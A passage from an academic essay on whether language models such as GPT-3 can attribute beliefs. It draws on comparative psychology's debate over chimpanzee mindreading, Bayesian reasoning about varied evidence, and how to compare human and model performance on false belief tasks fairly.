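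Researchers cannot apply the method of difference cleanly to mental states. To stop someone from seeing a piece of food, they have to turn the person's head, close the person's eyes or put up a barrier, and then the subject might be responding to the head, the eyes or the barrier. So they add the method of agreement and bring about the same mental state in many different ways. Halina summarises the resulting test in two criteria, where *ms* is the mindreader's internal variable in Penn and Povinelli's minimal definition:

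1. cs and ms vary together.
2. cs is the only thing that all the situations leading to ms have in common.

Povinelli's chimpanzees failed on both counts in the 1990s, and most psychologists then accepted that chimpanzees did not understand seeing, but later experiments changed their minds. Chimpanzees treated others as not seeing an object if the others faced away from it, faced it with closed eyes, or had an opaque barrier in front of them. They also preferred to steal food by reaching through an opaque tunnel instead of a transparent one, which required them to consider what a competitor *could* see, whatever the competitor was looking at. In any one of these experiments, a subject could be responding to the observable feature that the researchers changed. Halina argues that because the features differ between experiments, a subject that succeeds in all of them is treating closed eyes,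 a barrier and a turned head as members of one class, whose shared feature is that the agent does not see.

If a chimpanzee passes the same test a hundred times, we can be confident that it did not pass by luck, but it may have relied on the same observable cue every time. The twelve stories that Trott and colleagues wrote are only partly varied. They use different people, objects and places, which rules out an explanation that depends on books or baskets, but in all of them a character either witnesses a change or misses it.

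A researcher applying the method of agreement to Sean would need to give him the same belief in different ways, as in these invented continuations of his story. The last two columns show where Sean will look based on his belief, and where he will look according to the rule "if Sean watched the move, name the new place; if not, the old one".

| What happens | Going by Sean's belief | Going by whether he watched |
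|---|---|---|
| He is in the kitchen while Anna moves the book | box | box |
| He is asleep in his chair while she moves it | box | box |
| He is in the kitchen, and she phones to tell him about the move | basket | box |
| He watches the move, and she later tells him, falsely, that she has put the book back | box | basket |
| He misses the move, but glimpses the book through the weave of the basket | basket | box |

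A reader who used the simple rule would fail on the last three. Someone could patch the rule with clauses about phone calls, lies and loosely woven baskets, but each clause would be added only after the rule had failed. As the list of clauses grows, it becomes harder to say what the situations have in common, apart from what they lead Sean to believe.

Varying the tests helps only if the mental state stays the same while the situations change. Psychologists test theory of mind by asking people to read emotions from photographs of eyes, explain what characters in stories meant, or describe the movements of animated shapes. Trott and colleagues note that people's scores on these tests often don't correlate with one another. Doing well on all of them would be impressive, but it wouldn't necessarily show that a model groups many different situations by what someone believes.

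### Whiten's intervening variable

The psychologist Andrew Whiten compared an animal mindreader to a psychologist who studies thirst. A rat may have gone hours without water, eaten dry food or received a saline injection. Any of these may make it press a lever faster for water, drink more, and tolerate more bitter quinine in what it drinks. The psychologist could record a separate link from each cause to each effect, but it is simpler to suppose that every cause makes the rat thirsty and that thirst, an *intervening variable*, produces every effect. Similarly, an animal might treat several different scenes as cases in which a rival knows where the food is, and draw several conclusions from that.

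Connecting three causes directly to three effects takes nine links, while connecting them through an intervening variable takes only six (three in and three out). With ten of each, the numbers are 100 and 20. The intervening variable also makes learning faster, because a subject that discovers an eleventh way of coming to know something can immediately apply everything it has learned about those who know. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) presents a similar reply to the logical problem. Clatterbuck applies the criteria scientists use to choose between models to the models chimpanzees themselves might use, and argues that a mindreading model would give them an advantage.

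So the behaviour-reading hypothesis and the mindreading hypothesis differ in more than wording. On the first, a subject has a collection of separate links, and success in one situation is no reason to expect success in an unrelated one. On the second, the links pass through a common point, so a subject that has mastered several situations should cope with a new one. (With a language model, researchers can also look for the common point inside the network, which they could hardly do with Hare's chimpanzees.)

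### What the varied situations might still share

Halina's second criterion requires that the situations have nothing observable in common. Lurz argued that the experiments on seeing do not meet it. A competitor with its back turned, its eyes shut or a barrier in front of it lacks a direct line of gaze to the food, and a chimpanzee could respond to that geometrical fact without any concept of seeing. Halina agrees that a cue common to all the experiments would undermine the evidence, but denies that one exists, because the researchers deliberately varied the cues.

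That reply is inadequate if a direct line of gaze counts as a cue, since a direct line of gaze is present in nearly every case of seeing. Buckner gives two better replies. First, a chimpanzee has to combine head direction, eyes and barriers to work out a line of gaze, so it is unclear whether this is one cue or many. Second, a chimpanzee has little reason to care about lines of gaze in themselves. It wants to avoid a beating, and whether a dominant chimpanzee attacks depends on what that chimpanzee sees.

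Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tried to remove the shared cue altogether. Ravens hide food faster when other ravens are watching, and return less often to improve the hiding place. The experiment used two adjoining rooms connected by windows that could be covered. Each raven learned to look through a peephole in a window cover and find food that a person had hidden next door. Later the raven hid its own food with the windows covered and a peephole open, while a loudspeaker next door played the sounds of another raven. No other bird was there, so the raven had no gaze to follow.

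With the peephole open, the nine ravens that completed the experiment behaved much as they did when another bird could see them through an open window. They hid food faster and returned to it less than when the windows and peepholes were all closed. This is good evidence against the line-of-gaze explanation. But with so few birds, finding no significant difference between the peephole and the open window is weak evidence that the ravens treated them alike. The ravens also did not reliably hide food out of view of the peephole, so whatever they understood about being seen was limited.

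Heyes thinks both sides have neglected *submentalising*, her term for simple processes of learning, memory and attention that can imitate mindreading. Her example is an imaginary chimpanzee, Arthur, who keeps away from food if a dominant rival hid it or watched someone hide it. Arthur then sees the rival watching a third animal glance repeatedly at the hiding place, and he keeps away again. Whiten would count this transfer to a new situation as evidence of an intervening variable. But to Arthur, glancing at a place may simply look a lot like hiding something there, or he may have seen the two together so often that one reminds him of the other. In either case he could succeed in the new situation using the links he already had.

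Such processes have misled researchers. In one study that Heyes describes, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room more slowly when a human figure in the picture could see fewer dots than they could. The delay seemed to show that the adults automatically tracked what the figure saw, until other researchers replaced the figure with an arrow and got the same effect.

An older experiment shows why it matters how early in a test a subject succeeds. Povinelli and his colleagues trained chimpanzees to take advice about hidden food from a person who had been in the room when someone hid it, and not from a person who had been outside. Then they kept both people in the room and put a bag over one person's head. Across 30 trials the chimpanzees preferred the person without the bag, but a later analysis found that they had chosen at random in the first five. They had probably learned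 a second cue during the test. Povinelli now denies that first trials have any special status, because an animal could pass even these by behaviour-reading. It could, but immediate success at least rules out learning during the test.

Halina responds to Heyes in a second paper, Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*. She argues that it is easy to invent a process that would have produced any given result, and that research would stop if experimenters had to exclude every such process. A critic should therefore provide independent evidence that the proposed process was likely to be at work in that experiment. This is sensible advice about which follow-up experiments to run, but it is less convincing as a rule about what to believe, because a plausible rival explanation weakens the evidence even if nobody has tested it.

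Povinelli argues that if behaviour-reading could explain every result, having many results that are all consistent with mindreading doesn't help. What people had seen wild chimpanzees do was already consistent with mindreading in many cases before anyone ran an experiment, so if that were enough, there would have been no reason to run any. He also does not accept that new materials make much difference. When Tomasello interrupted Povinelli's lecture in Salzburg to say that his chimpanzees had never seen the little Plexiglas barriers before, Povinelli answered that a chimpanzee's ideas about barriers are abstract and come from a lifetime of looking through and around things. Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue more generally that researchers have no principled way to make a task similar enough to an animal's past experience for the animal to make sense of it, but different enough to force it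 to use higher-order reasoning.

The complaint about novelty is a good one, and it will matter for language models. But the argument about wild chimpanzees depends on the assumption that a result is evidence for mindreading only if nothing else could explain it, and hardly any evidence in science meets that standard. A result can favour one explanation over another if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. Experiments are worth running because they can make that difference larger than casual observation does.

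### How much variety is worth

Halina's second paper draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a *severe test*, a test that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. Suppose a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more shows a runner at 50 kilograms both before and after a marathon. The reading is consistent with the claim that the runner lost less than half a kilogram, but it isn't evidence for that claim, because the scale would have given the same reading if the claim were false. Halina argues that each mindreading experiment could have gone against the mindreading hypothesis, and that the more of its predictions succeed, the less likely it is to be false. She thinks behaviour-reading has not been put at risk in this way. She compares its defenders to a marksman who shoots at a board and then draws the target around the holes, because they devise a rule to fit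 each result after it arrives.

Psychologists usually set their statistical threshold so that an experiment has less than a 5% chance of producing a positive result if the condition makes no difference. This makes the experiment a severe test of the hypothesis that the condition makes no difference, but not of a rival explanation that predicts the same positive result. How severely the experiment tests a rival depends on how likely a positive result would be if that rival were true.

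A Bayesian calculation with illustrative numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose we initially put the odds that a model tracks beliefs, rather than using some shortcut, at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%). A belief tracker passes any test with probability 0.9, since even a competent subject sometimes makes mistakes. It therefore passes three tests with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Now suppose that the rival has at most one shortcut for each format, where a format is a kind of story, such as one about a moved object or a misleading label. There is a 0.6 chance that its shortcut works for a given format. Once it has worked, it will almost certainly work again on the next story of the same kind, so the chance rises to 0.95. To update, we multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the two hypotheses' chances of passing all three tests:

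posterior odds = (1/4) × P(three passes | belief tracking) / P(three passes | rival)

| Rival and tests | Rival's chance of passing all three | Ratio | Probability of belief tracking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, three tests in one format | 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.54 | 1.35 | about 25% |
| One shortcut per format, three formats | 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 | 3.4 | about 46% |
| Has read accounts of every format | 0.85³ ≈ 0.61 | 1.2 | about 23% |

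In the first row, only the first success raises the probability, from 20% to about 27%. The next two lower it slightly, because a shortcut that works is even more reliable than an imperfect belief tracker. In the second row, every success multiplies the odds by 1.5, because the rival explanation requires luck each time. Success in four formats would make belief tracking more likely than not. If the model passed in two formats and failed in the third, the probability would fall to about 12%.

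Philosophers of science have worked out when variety has this effect. Branden Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001) treats two pieces of evidence as independent when each supports the hypothesis equally strongly whether or not we already have the other. The tests in the second row meet this condition, but those in the first do not. Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) argues that what counts as variety depends on the rival explanation. A new test adds something if it can distinguish the hypothesis from a rival explanation of the earlier successes. Changing Sean's name and the colour of his sweater would therefore add almost nothing, but including a phone call from Anna could add a lot.

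Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann show in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that varied evidence is not always better. If we don't know whether an instrument is reliable, a second positive report from it can sometimes support a hypothesis more than a positive report from a different instrument, because the agreement makes it more likely that the first instrument works. Similarly, if the main worry about a model is that it guessed, more stories of the same kind are a good way to find out. Varied stories are more valuable once guessing is implausible but the model might still be using shortcuts.

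The calculation also depends on the starting odds, which nobody knows how to set for a language model. Someone who starts by assigning zero probability to the model having the ability will still assign zero no matter how many formats it passes, which is axiomatic rejection in Bayesian terms.

### A learner that has read about every format

The last row of the table is the difficult case for language models. In it, the rival has learned a separate method for each format because people have written about all of them. It passes each test with probability 0.85, almost as often as a belief tracker, so three successes in three different formats barely change the odds. Even successes in 24 different formats would leave belief tracking slightly less likely than not.

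This rival is much more plausible for a language model than for a chimpanzee. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children encounter between 3 and 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 was trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered. The training text of such a model includes novels about mistaken lovers, reports of card tricks, and many psychology papers about false belief tasks. Halina asked critics for independent evidence that a rival process was likely to be at work. Critics had little such evidence for chimpanzees, but language models are known to learn regularities in text, because their developers train them to do so.

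Writing new stories helps only partly. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Kosinski (2024) had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false belief tasks. As with Sean's story, a model could not have memorised the answers, but it could still have learned how stories of that kind usually continue. Povinelli made the same objection about the Plexiglas barriers, and it is stronger for models because their training text covers far more than any one chimpanzee's experience.

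But "it learned the pattern from text" can mean two things. A model might have learned a separate rule for each format, so that its rule for moved objects does not help it predict what a character who has been lied to will do. Or it might have learned what the formats have in common, so that being asleep, being absent, being lied to and reading a wrong label all have the same effect on its predictions of what a character will do. The second possibility is not really a rival to belief tracking, because such a model groups situations by what they lead someone to believe and uses the grouping to predict behaviour, which is what Halina's criteria and Whiten's intervening variable require. Learning to do this from text does not count against the model, just as learning it from conversation would not count against a child.

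Testing the model on a format it has never read about could, at least in principle, distinguish the two, because separate rules would not help it there. If the chance of passing under the rival explanation fell back to 0.6, three such formats would again raise the probability to about 46%. Buckner treats this kind of learning as the mark of representing something beyond one's current evidence. On his account, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, an animal represents seeing if it can learn new signs of seeing and if it picks up those signs because they indicate what others see. It need not be able to learn every sign or get every case right.

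Heyes proposed a similar test for animals. A chimpanzee or raven would first learn from its own experience that it can see through a screen with a red border but not through one with a blue border, although the two look the same from a distance. It would then watch a competitor behind one of the screens. Since it has never seen how others behave behind either screen, it has no ready-made rule linking border colour to what a competitor will do. A written version would introduce an invented fact and let the model work out the consequences. For instance, a story could say that a certain tea makes people forget the past hour, and have Sean drink it just after he has watched Anna move the book. A reader who works out what Sean now believes will expect him to look in the box.

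Potions that make people forget are common in fiction, and with so much training text, a tester can rarely be sure that a format is new to a model. The value of a success will therefore often lie between the second and third rows of the table. Using stranger formats or combining several unusual conditions in one story brings it closer to the second row. But if the story is too strange, the model may fail only because it lost track of the story.

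*Three Responses to the Logical Problem*, a set of lecture slides, accepts Halina's first reply but asks why a subject could not track mental states in a wide variety of circumstances without representing them. How serious this objection is depends on the definition of belief attribution. Such tracking is enough for the minimal definition if it depends on an internal variable that the subject uses, but it is not enough for the demanding one. A model could make correct predictions about Sean whether he was asleep, had been lied to or had drunk tea that made him forget, and still not understand that beliefs can misrepresent the world.

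## Giving humans the same test

The argument from varied experiments relies on judging a model's answers by a human standard. It therefore includes a *parity condition*, which requires researchers to give people and models the same tests and judge both by the same standard.

### What makes a test the same

People and models should at least get identical items with identical instructions. Jones and colleagues did this for their six tasks, and they did not reword the instructions to improve GPT-3's answers. Answers should also take a comparable form and be scored by the same standard. Two of the six tasks required free-text explanations, such as why a character had said something untrue. The assistants who scored the model's explanations scored human ones in the same batch and did not know that a model had written any of them.

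Researchers also have to measure how well people do. In the first version of his study, Kosinski did not give his new false belief stories to any human participants, so readers could compare the models only with children in earlier studies. Researchers cannot assume that people would get everything right, since average human accuracy across the tasks that Jones and colleagues used ranged from 46%, on questions about the characters' feelings in a Hemingway story, to 86%, on explaining why characters say things they do not mean.

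*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that the human sample should be large enough and new to the task. It is hard to ensure that either people or models are new to false belief tasks, since the models' training data probably includes descriptions of them and the undergraduates who often take part may have heard about them in a lecture.

Even careful experiments leave some differences in how people and models are tested. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 language model agents in two repeated games against a computer opponent. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, so the employee does better by anticipating the employer. People and models faced the same payoffs and opponents, but under different conditions.

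| Difference | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A model can consult the whole passage while it answers, but a participant cannot look back | Favours the model |
| People had three or four seconds to choose in the games, and had to remember earlier rounds that the model's prompt listed | Favours the model |
| In many tasks, people answer several items in a row, while the model meets each one afresh | Could favour either, since people may learn or get tired |
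| Researchers drop inattentive participants but usually keep all of a model's answers | Favours the people |

Sohail and colleagues also deliberately renamed the three choices in rock-paper-scissors J, Q and Z for the models, because models have biases in the ordinary game. The wording was then no longer identical, but the change removed a difficulty unrelated to predicting an opponent. *Thinking Animals* makes the general point that presenting several species with the same task does not mean giving them the same test.

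The medium can matter in a similar way. Psychologists usually act out false belief stories for children with dolls or puppets. Hu and colleagues point out that every detail in a written story is one the writer chose to mention, and readers may look for a reason. Trott and colleagues avoided a mismatch by giving adults the same written passages as GPT-3, but the decades of evidence from puppet shows therefore support their test only indirectly.

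### The participants who failed the checks

Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them a dollar each. Each person read one passage at their own pace, then typed a single word on a new page to complete the final sentence. They then answered two questions about where the object had really been at the start and end of the story. Because each person read only one passage, they could not learn from earlier ones. GPT-3 also processed each passage independently.

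The researchers dropped 13 people who were not native speakers of English, 513 who got at least one of the two checking questions wrong, and 17 who completed the sentence with a word other than the two locations. That left 613 people, or 53% of the original sample. They had registered these rules in advance, but they also did an unplanned analysis of everyone's answers.

| Whose answers count | Accuracy |
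|---|---|
| All participants, with any other word marked wrong | 55.8% |
| All participants who named one of the two locations | 73.1% |
| The 613 who remained after all exclusions | 82.7% |
| GPT-3, choosing between the two locations | 74.5% |

People did better than GPT-3 if we count only those who remained after the exclusions, and slightly worse if we count everyone who named a location.

Trott and colleagues think the higher figure is probably the better estimate of how attentive people perform. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither location, which suggests that those participants had hardly read the story. Mechanical Turk is known for bots and poor data. The researchers also note that they had not planned the analysis that gave the lower figure, and that psychologists often assume healthy adults are nearly perfect at the task.

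Arithmetic on their percentages supports them. The whole sample gave about 645 correct answers, and the 613 retained participants gave about 507 of those, so the 543 people who were dropped gave only about 138. Roughly 270 of the dropped people had named one of the two locations, so they were right about 51% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. Someone who read attentively but ignored Sean's belief would also be right about half the time, but would know where the book was and so pass the checks.

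The higher figure is still open to objection. The assumption that adults are nearly perfect is a poor reason to prefer it, because the experiment was meant partly to measure human accuracy. The checking questions also test more than attention. Someone who read the passage but mixed up the box and the basket would fail them, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such checks could inflate estimates of human performance.

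More seriously, the researchers applied the filter only to the human data. GPT-3 answered both checking questions correctly on 86% of the passages, but its score of 74.5% (143 of 192) includes the 27 or so passages on which it got at least one checking question wrong. Without those passages, its score could have been anywhere from about 70% to about 87%, depending on how many of its 49 errors were among them. It would probably have been higher than 74.5%, since a reader who has lost track of the book is more likely to be wrong about where Sean will look.

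If we want to know whether someone who has followed the story can work out what Sean believes, 82.7% is the better human standard, but GPT-3's score should then also exclude the passages it did not follow. If we want to know how a model compares with whoever answers an online survey, 73.1% is more relevant. The argument from varied experiments is about the ability to attribute beliefs, so it needs the first comparison, with the same filter on both sides. Without the filter, the human score can include random words typed by bots, which are not evidence of people's abilities.

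Jones and colleagues reran one of their tasks with undergraduates after 70% of the Mechanical Turk participants failed the criteria. In the Hemingway task, GPT-3 did better than 73% of all participants on questions about characters' mental states. But it also answered every reading comprehension question correctly, and compared with the 55 people who did the same, its score on the mental-state questions was only average.

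### Comparing models with an ideal person

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation*, from anthropocentrism and confabulation, for the mistake of judging other animals against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that the same bias can distort comparisons between people and artificial systems. Critics have examined the systems' performance sceptically, but have paid very little attention to how researchers choose and score the human performance used for comparison.

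It would be a mistake to deny that GPT-3 could attribute beliefs merely because it got a quarter of the passages wrong, because even the participants who had passed the checks got about one in six wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with measured human performance whenever possible. They also note that people do worse on some of the altered stories that researchers have used to show that models fail.

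The human average can also be too high a standard. One task in the Jones study tests reasoning about beliefs within beliefs, such as what Anne knows that Bob believes about Charlie. GPT-3 scored significantly below the human average, but better than about 16% of the students. We would not conclude that those students cannot attribute beliefs, so GPT-3's higher score does not by itself show that it lacks the ability.

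The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that what a person or machine does in an experiment (*performance*) may not reveal what they can do (*competence*). *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises his proposals for fair comparisons: limit machines as humans are limited, limit humans as machines are limited, and align the tasks with the species performing them. These general proposals are easy to apply to Sean's story. Researchers could let people reread the passage, giving them the same access to it as the model has. They could also make both people and the model choose between "box" and "basket", and replace wording that confuses only one of them, as Sohail and colleagues did in rock-paper-scissors.

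Unequal preparation can also change the result. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, gives an example from grammar in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* Earlier work had suggested that language models were less reliable than people at handling clauses nested inside other clauses. But only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, with much less content than the human training, they did better than the people had.

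A researcher could abuse this approach by adjusting a test until the model passed. In the inspection game, GPT-4.1 earned significantly less than people when it was asked only to choose a move. When Sohail and colleagues asked it to predict its opponent's choice first, its earnings no longer differed significantly from people's. That prompt seems different from letting people reread a story. Rereading reduces the demands on memory, which is not the ability being tested, whereas the prompt tells the model to do something close to what the game was supposed to measure. A sensible rule would be to help both people and models with demands such as memory, but leave them to realise for themselves that someone else's beliefs matter.

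### Whether the tests work for people

Premise 3 of the argument is that we would ascribe the ability to human participants if they behaved this way. This assumes the tests show belief attribution in people, which psychologists have disputed since long before anyone gave the tests to language models.

Bloom and German offered two reasons in 2000 to stop using the false belief task as a test of theory of mind. The first is that passing it takes other abilities. A child has to follow what two characters do, remember two locations, and understand that the experimenter is asking where someone *will* look, not where she *should* look. Three-year-olds usually fail, but they also fail when an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. They even fail a task with no photographs or beliefs. In that task, there is a box and a basket, and the children see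 a marble put in the box and hidden behind a screen. They then watch someone move a second marble from a copy of the box to a copy of the basket, and have to say where the hidden marble is. Their trouble with false beliefs may therefore come from a general difficulty with setting aside what is in front of them.

The second reason is that theory of mind includes much more than reasoning about false beliefs. In one experiment, two-year-olds saw someone put a toy on a high shelf. When they later asked a parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. These children were too young to pass a standard false belief task, but they seemed to take account of what their parents knew.

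Both are mostly reasons not to draw conclusions from failure. Bloom and German write that success is informative, and that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. So their paper does little to weaken premise 3, which is about success. It does give some reason not to conclude that a model lacks the ability when it fails, because the model might be having trouble with something other than beliefs.

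How children understand the question can also affect their performance on true belief tasks. *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) investigated whether this could explain why older children sometimes do worse on these tasks than younger ones. An older child may wonder why an adult is asking something so obvious and look for a less obvious answer.

A more direct challenge to premise 3 is that people's scores on different tests of theory of mind are often only weakly related. In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) reviewed results from two popular tests, one that asks people to explain what story characters say and one that asks them to read emotions from photographs of eyes. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between the two was 0.089. A correlation that small means that scores on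 one test account for less than 1% of the variation in scores on the other. Even scores on different false belief tasks sometimes fail to correlate.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list studies in which the tests failed to predict how people behave or feel towards others. In one, scores did not significantly predict the everyday social skills of 398 children, and in another they did not predict empathy or emotional understanding in 484 adults. Trott and colleagues cite similar doubts about tests for older children and adolescents.

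Language skills often predict the scores much better. In one study, comprehension of spoken language accounted for nearly half of the variation in false belief scores, and in another, vocabulary accounted for nearly three quarters. This is a particular problem for comparisons with language models, which are trained mainly on language. If language ability explains much of who passes and who fails, a model might pass because of its skill with language.

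Gernsbacher and Yergeau were collecting failures in order to challenge a particular claim about autism, but other studies have found closer agreement between tests. *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood* (2016) found that children's scores on the test about story characters and on one that uses silent films reflected a common factor, which was highly stable when the researchers retested the children a month later.

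A weak correlation is also limited evidence against a test, because correlations depend on differences between people, and a test can require an ability without ranking people by it. For example, nearly every adult can count to ten, so among adults a counting test would correlate with almost nothing, although nobody could pass it without being able to count. Similarly, most adults may be able to attribute beliefs, and their scores may differ mainly because of vocabulary or concentration. This defence of the tests is weaker for children, whose abilities do differ, and it does not explain why the tests would fail to predict children's social behaviour.

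These results are stronger evidence against a single broad ability called theory of mind than against the idea that people attribute beliefs. Trott and colleagues limited their claims to belief attribution partly for this reason.

### Parity works in both directions

Suppose a model passes every test that we accept as evidence that people can attribute beliefs. If the same evidence should count equally for models and people, we can either credit the model with the ability or doubt the tests. Someone who assumes from the start that models lack the ability would doubt the tests. Kosinski presented his results as a choice of this kind, but someone who thinks the tests are valid only for people would reject that choice.

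There is some reason to doubt the tests, because people may use some of the same shortcuts as models. Jones and colleagues note growing evidence that people are sensitive to the statistics of language, so a flaw in a test's wording could help them too. In 2026, Trott and colleagues compared their human data with 41 language models and found an example of this sensitivity. People were more likely to name the object's original location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whatever John had seen. The models had the same bias on average, and the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' effects. One possible explanation is that saying someone *thinks* something often hints that it isn't true, and that people and models can both learn this from how others use the word.

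In this experiment the bias could not produce a high overall score, because both closing sentences appeared equally often with true and false beliefs, so it would raise scores for one kind of belief and lower them for the other. People were also more sensitive to what the character had seen than any of the 41 models were, so the statistics of language, as those models had learned them, did not fully explain people's answers. But in a less carefully balanced test, people might be credited with attributing beliefs when they had only responded to a similar cue.

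A reader can doubt the tests without doubting that people attribute beliefs. Our confidence that adults do so comes mostly from everyday life, where they lie, keep secrets, plan surprises and correct one another's mistakes. If every false belief task turned out to be worthless, psychologists would have to reconsider when children acquire the ability, but nobody would conclude that adults lack it.

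This complicates premise 3, because, as Millière and Buckner observe, we interpret a test result in the light of what we already know about whoever took the test. Suppose passing a test is three times as likely for someone who attributes beliefs as for someone who does not, and suppose that this holds for both people and models. The odds then triple in either case, but the conclusions can be very different:

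| Who passes | Odds of having the ability before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary adult | 99 to 1 | 297 to 1 | 99.7% |
| A model | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

Treating humans and models alike therefore means giving a success the same weight for both, though the verdicts may still differ. A critic can consistently credit an adult with the ability and not the model, as long as the critic has some reason to think the adult was more likely to have it before the test. The model's defender can reply that enough varied successes would make this initial difference hardly matter.

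Adults are a poor guide to how demanding the standard should be, because we would credit them with the ability to attribute beliefs whatever they scored. When 17% of the answers from attentive participants were wrong, nobody concluded that some of those participants lacked the ability. Young children are a better guide, because psychologists are unsure whether they have the ability and use tests to decide.

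Three-year-olds often pass false-belief tasks when an experimenter simplifies the question, makes the object's move less noticeable, or gives them a memory aid. Some researchers conclude that the children understood false beliefs all along and that the standard task was too hard for them. But the psychologist Alison Gopnik, whom Bloom and German quote, thought such results showed at best "some fragile and fragmentary false-belief understanding" in some three-year-olds under some conditions. By that standard, a model that succeeded only under favourable conditions would deserve no more credit than those children.

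## How closely models have matched humans

Researchers who report that a model matched people on a test of belief attribution can mean anything from the model doing better than guessing to its answers predicting people's answers, so it helps to separate five grades of matching.

| Grade of match | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The model's answers shift in the right direction when a character's belief changes |
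| Equal average | The model gets about as many answers right as people do on average |
| Within the human range | The model's score is one that an attentive participant might well get |
| Shared errors | The model goes wrong on the items that people find hard, and in the same way |
| Full prediction | Once researchers know the model's answers, knowing what the character believes does not help them predict people's answers any better |

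The grades are not strictly ordered. A model with a perfect score does not share people's errors, and a model can score well below the human average but above many individuals, as GPT-3 did on tests of beliefs within beliefs.

The argument from varied experiments does not require all five kinds of match. We credit adults with the ability almost regardless of their scores, so scoring near the bottom of the human range would be a lenient standard. But a model that matched the human average on many different tests, and was sensitive to what the characters believed, would behave as people do in the sense the argument requires. Shared errors and full prediction matter more for other questions, such as whether models and people reach their answers in similar ways, and how much of the human ability could come from language.

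### Predicting people's answers from a model's

Trott and colleagues used a *distributional baseline analysis* to test whether GPT-3 could fully predict people's answers. GPT-3 had learned almost entirely from text, so they used its probabilities to estimate what the statistics of language predict. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains the reasoning. If those statistics completely explain people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce the ability to attribute beliefs. If a character's knowledge still affects people's answers after researchers control for those statistics, people presumably also draw on something else, such as experience outside language or an innate mechanism.

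The analysis has five steps:

1. People complete each passage, and the researchers record whether they name the place where the object started or the place where it ended up.
2. The researchers feed the same passage to the language model and calculate its log-odds.
3. They fit a regression that predicts people's answers from the log-odds and from features of the wording, namely the closing sentence, which location the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last.
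4. They fit a second regression that also includes the character's *knowledge state*, meaning whether he knows about the move.
5. They check whether the second regression fits people's answers better than the first by more than chance would explain.

In symbols:

base: answer ~ log-odds + wording

full: answer ~ log-odds + wording + knowledge state

χ² = 2 × (log-likelihood of full − log-likelihood of base)

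People responded to what Sean knew in a way that GPT-3's probabilities did not capture. Trott and colleagues found that adding his knowledge state to those probabilities improved the prediction of people's responses (χ² = 30.4). If knowledge state added nothing, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

GPT-3 fell short because its log-odds varied from passage to passage in ways that people's answers did not. A weak response to Sean's knowledge would not by itself produce this result, because the regression multiplies the log-odds by whatever number fits best. If a model's log-odds were always +0.1 when Sean missed the move and −0.1 when he saw it, they would carry exactly the same information as the knowledge state, so adding the knowledge state would not improve the fit. For the same reason, a model that always gave the right answer with the same confidence would leave no effect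 of knowledge unexplained, even though it would make none of the mistakes people make.

Even if a model fully predicted people's behaviour, that would not show that people rely on the statistics of language, either. As Trott and colleagues point out, people's behaviour might come from an innate capacity, even though a model learns to imitate it from text.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

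Researchers often claim that a model and people have equal averages because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. One of the six tasks that Jones and colleagues gave to GPT-3 shows how this can go wrong. A heater is broken, a character makes a remark such as "it's cold in here", and participants had to say whether the character was asking for the heater to be turned on. The remark may well be a request if the speaker doesn't know the heater is broken, but a speaker who does know is probably just complaining.

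GPT-3 favoured "yes" for every passage, so it was right only when the speaker was unaware of the obstacle, and it scored 50%. People averaged 62%. The difference was not significant (p = .414), so by that criterion GPT-3 matched people.

But people's answers depended on what the speaker knew, while the researchers detected no such effect even in GPT-3's underlying probabilities. A program that always printed "yes" would have scored just as well. Comparing averages did not reveal this difference because an average shows only how many answers were right, not which ones.

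A non-significant result is compatible with no difference between a model and humans, but it may be just as compatible with a large one. If a model gets half of 32 items right, for example, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so a human average of 62% would not differ significantly from the model's score. People also scored close to guessing on indirect requests, which left a model little room to do worse.

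### GPT-3

GPT-3 scored 74.5% on Trott and colleagues' 192 passages, and the human participants who remained after filtering scored 82.7%. The gap might have closed if the researchers had applied the same filter to both. The log-odds GPT-3 gave to the two possible locations shifted with what the character knew, whether the closing sentence described what he thought or where he went, and they shifted more when it described where he went. Size and training made a large difference. The smallest versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance. When the researchers took the most probable next word as the answer, the largest version scored 60%, and one with further training on instructions scored 73%.

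Jones and colleagues used that last version for their six tasks. In the test of beliefs within beliefs, participants chose which of two continuations fitted a story, and the right choice depended on up to seven nested mental states. In the test of "some" and "not all", David might order three pizzas, look at one or more of them, and report that some have cheese in the crust. His choice of "some" suggests that not all of them do if he has looked at all three, but not if he has looked at only two.

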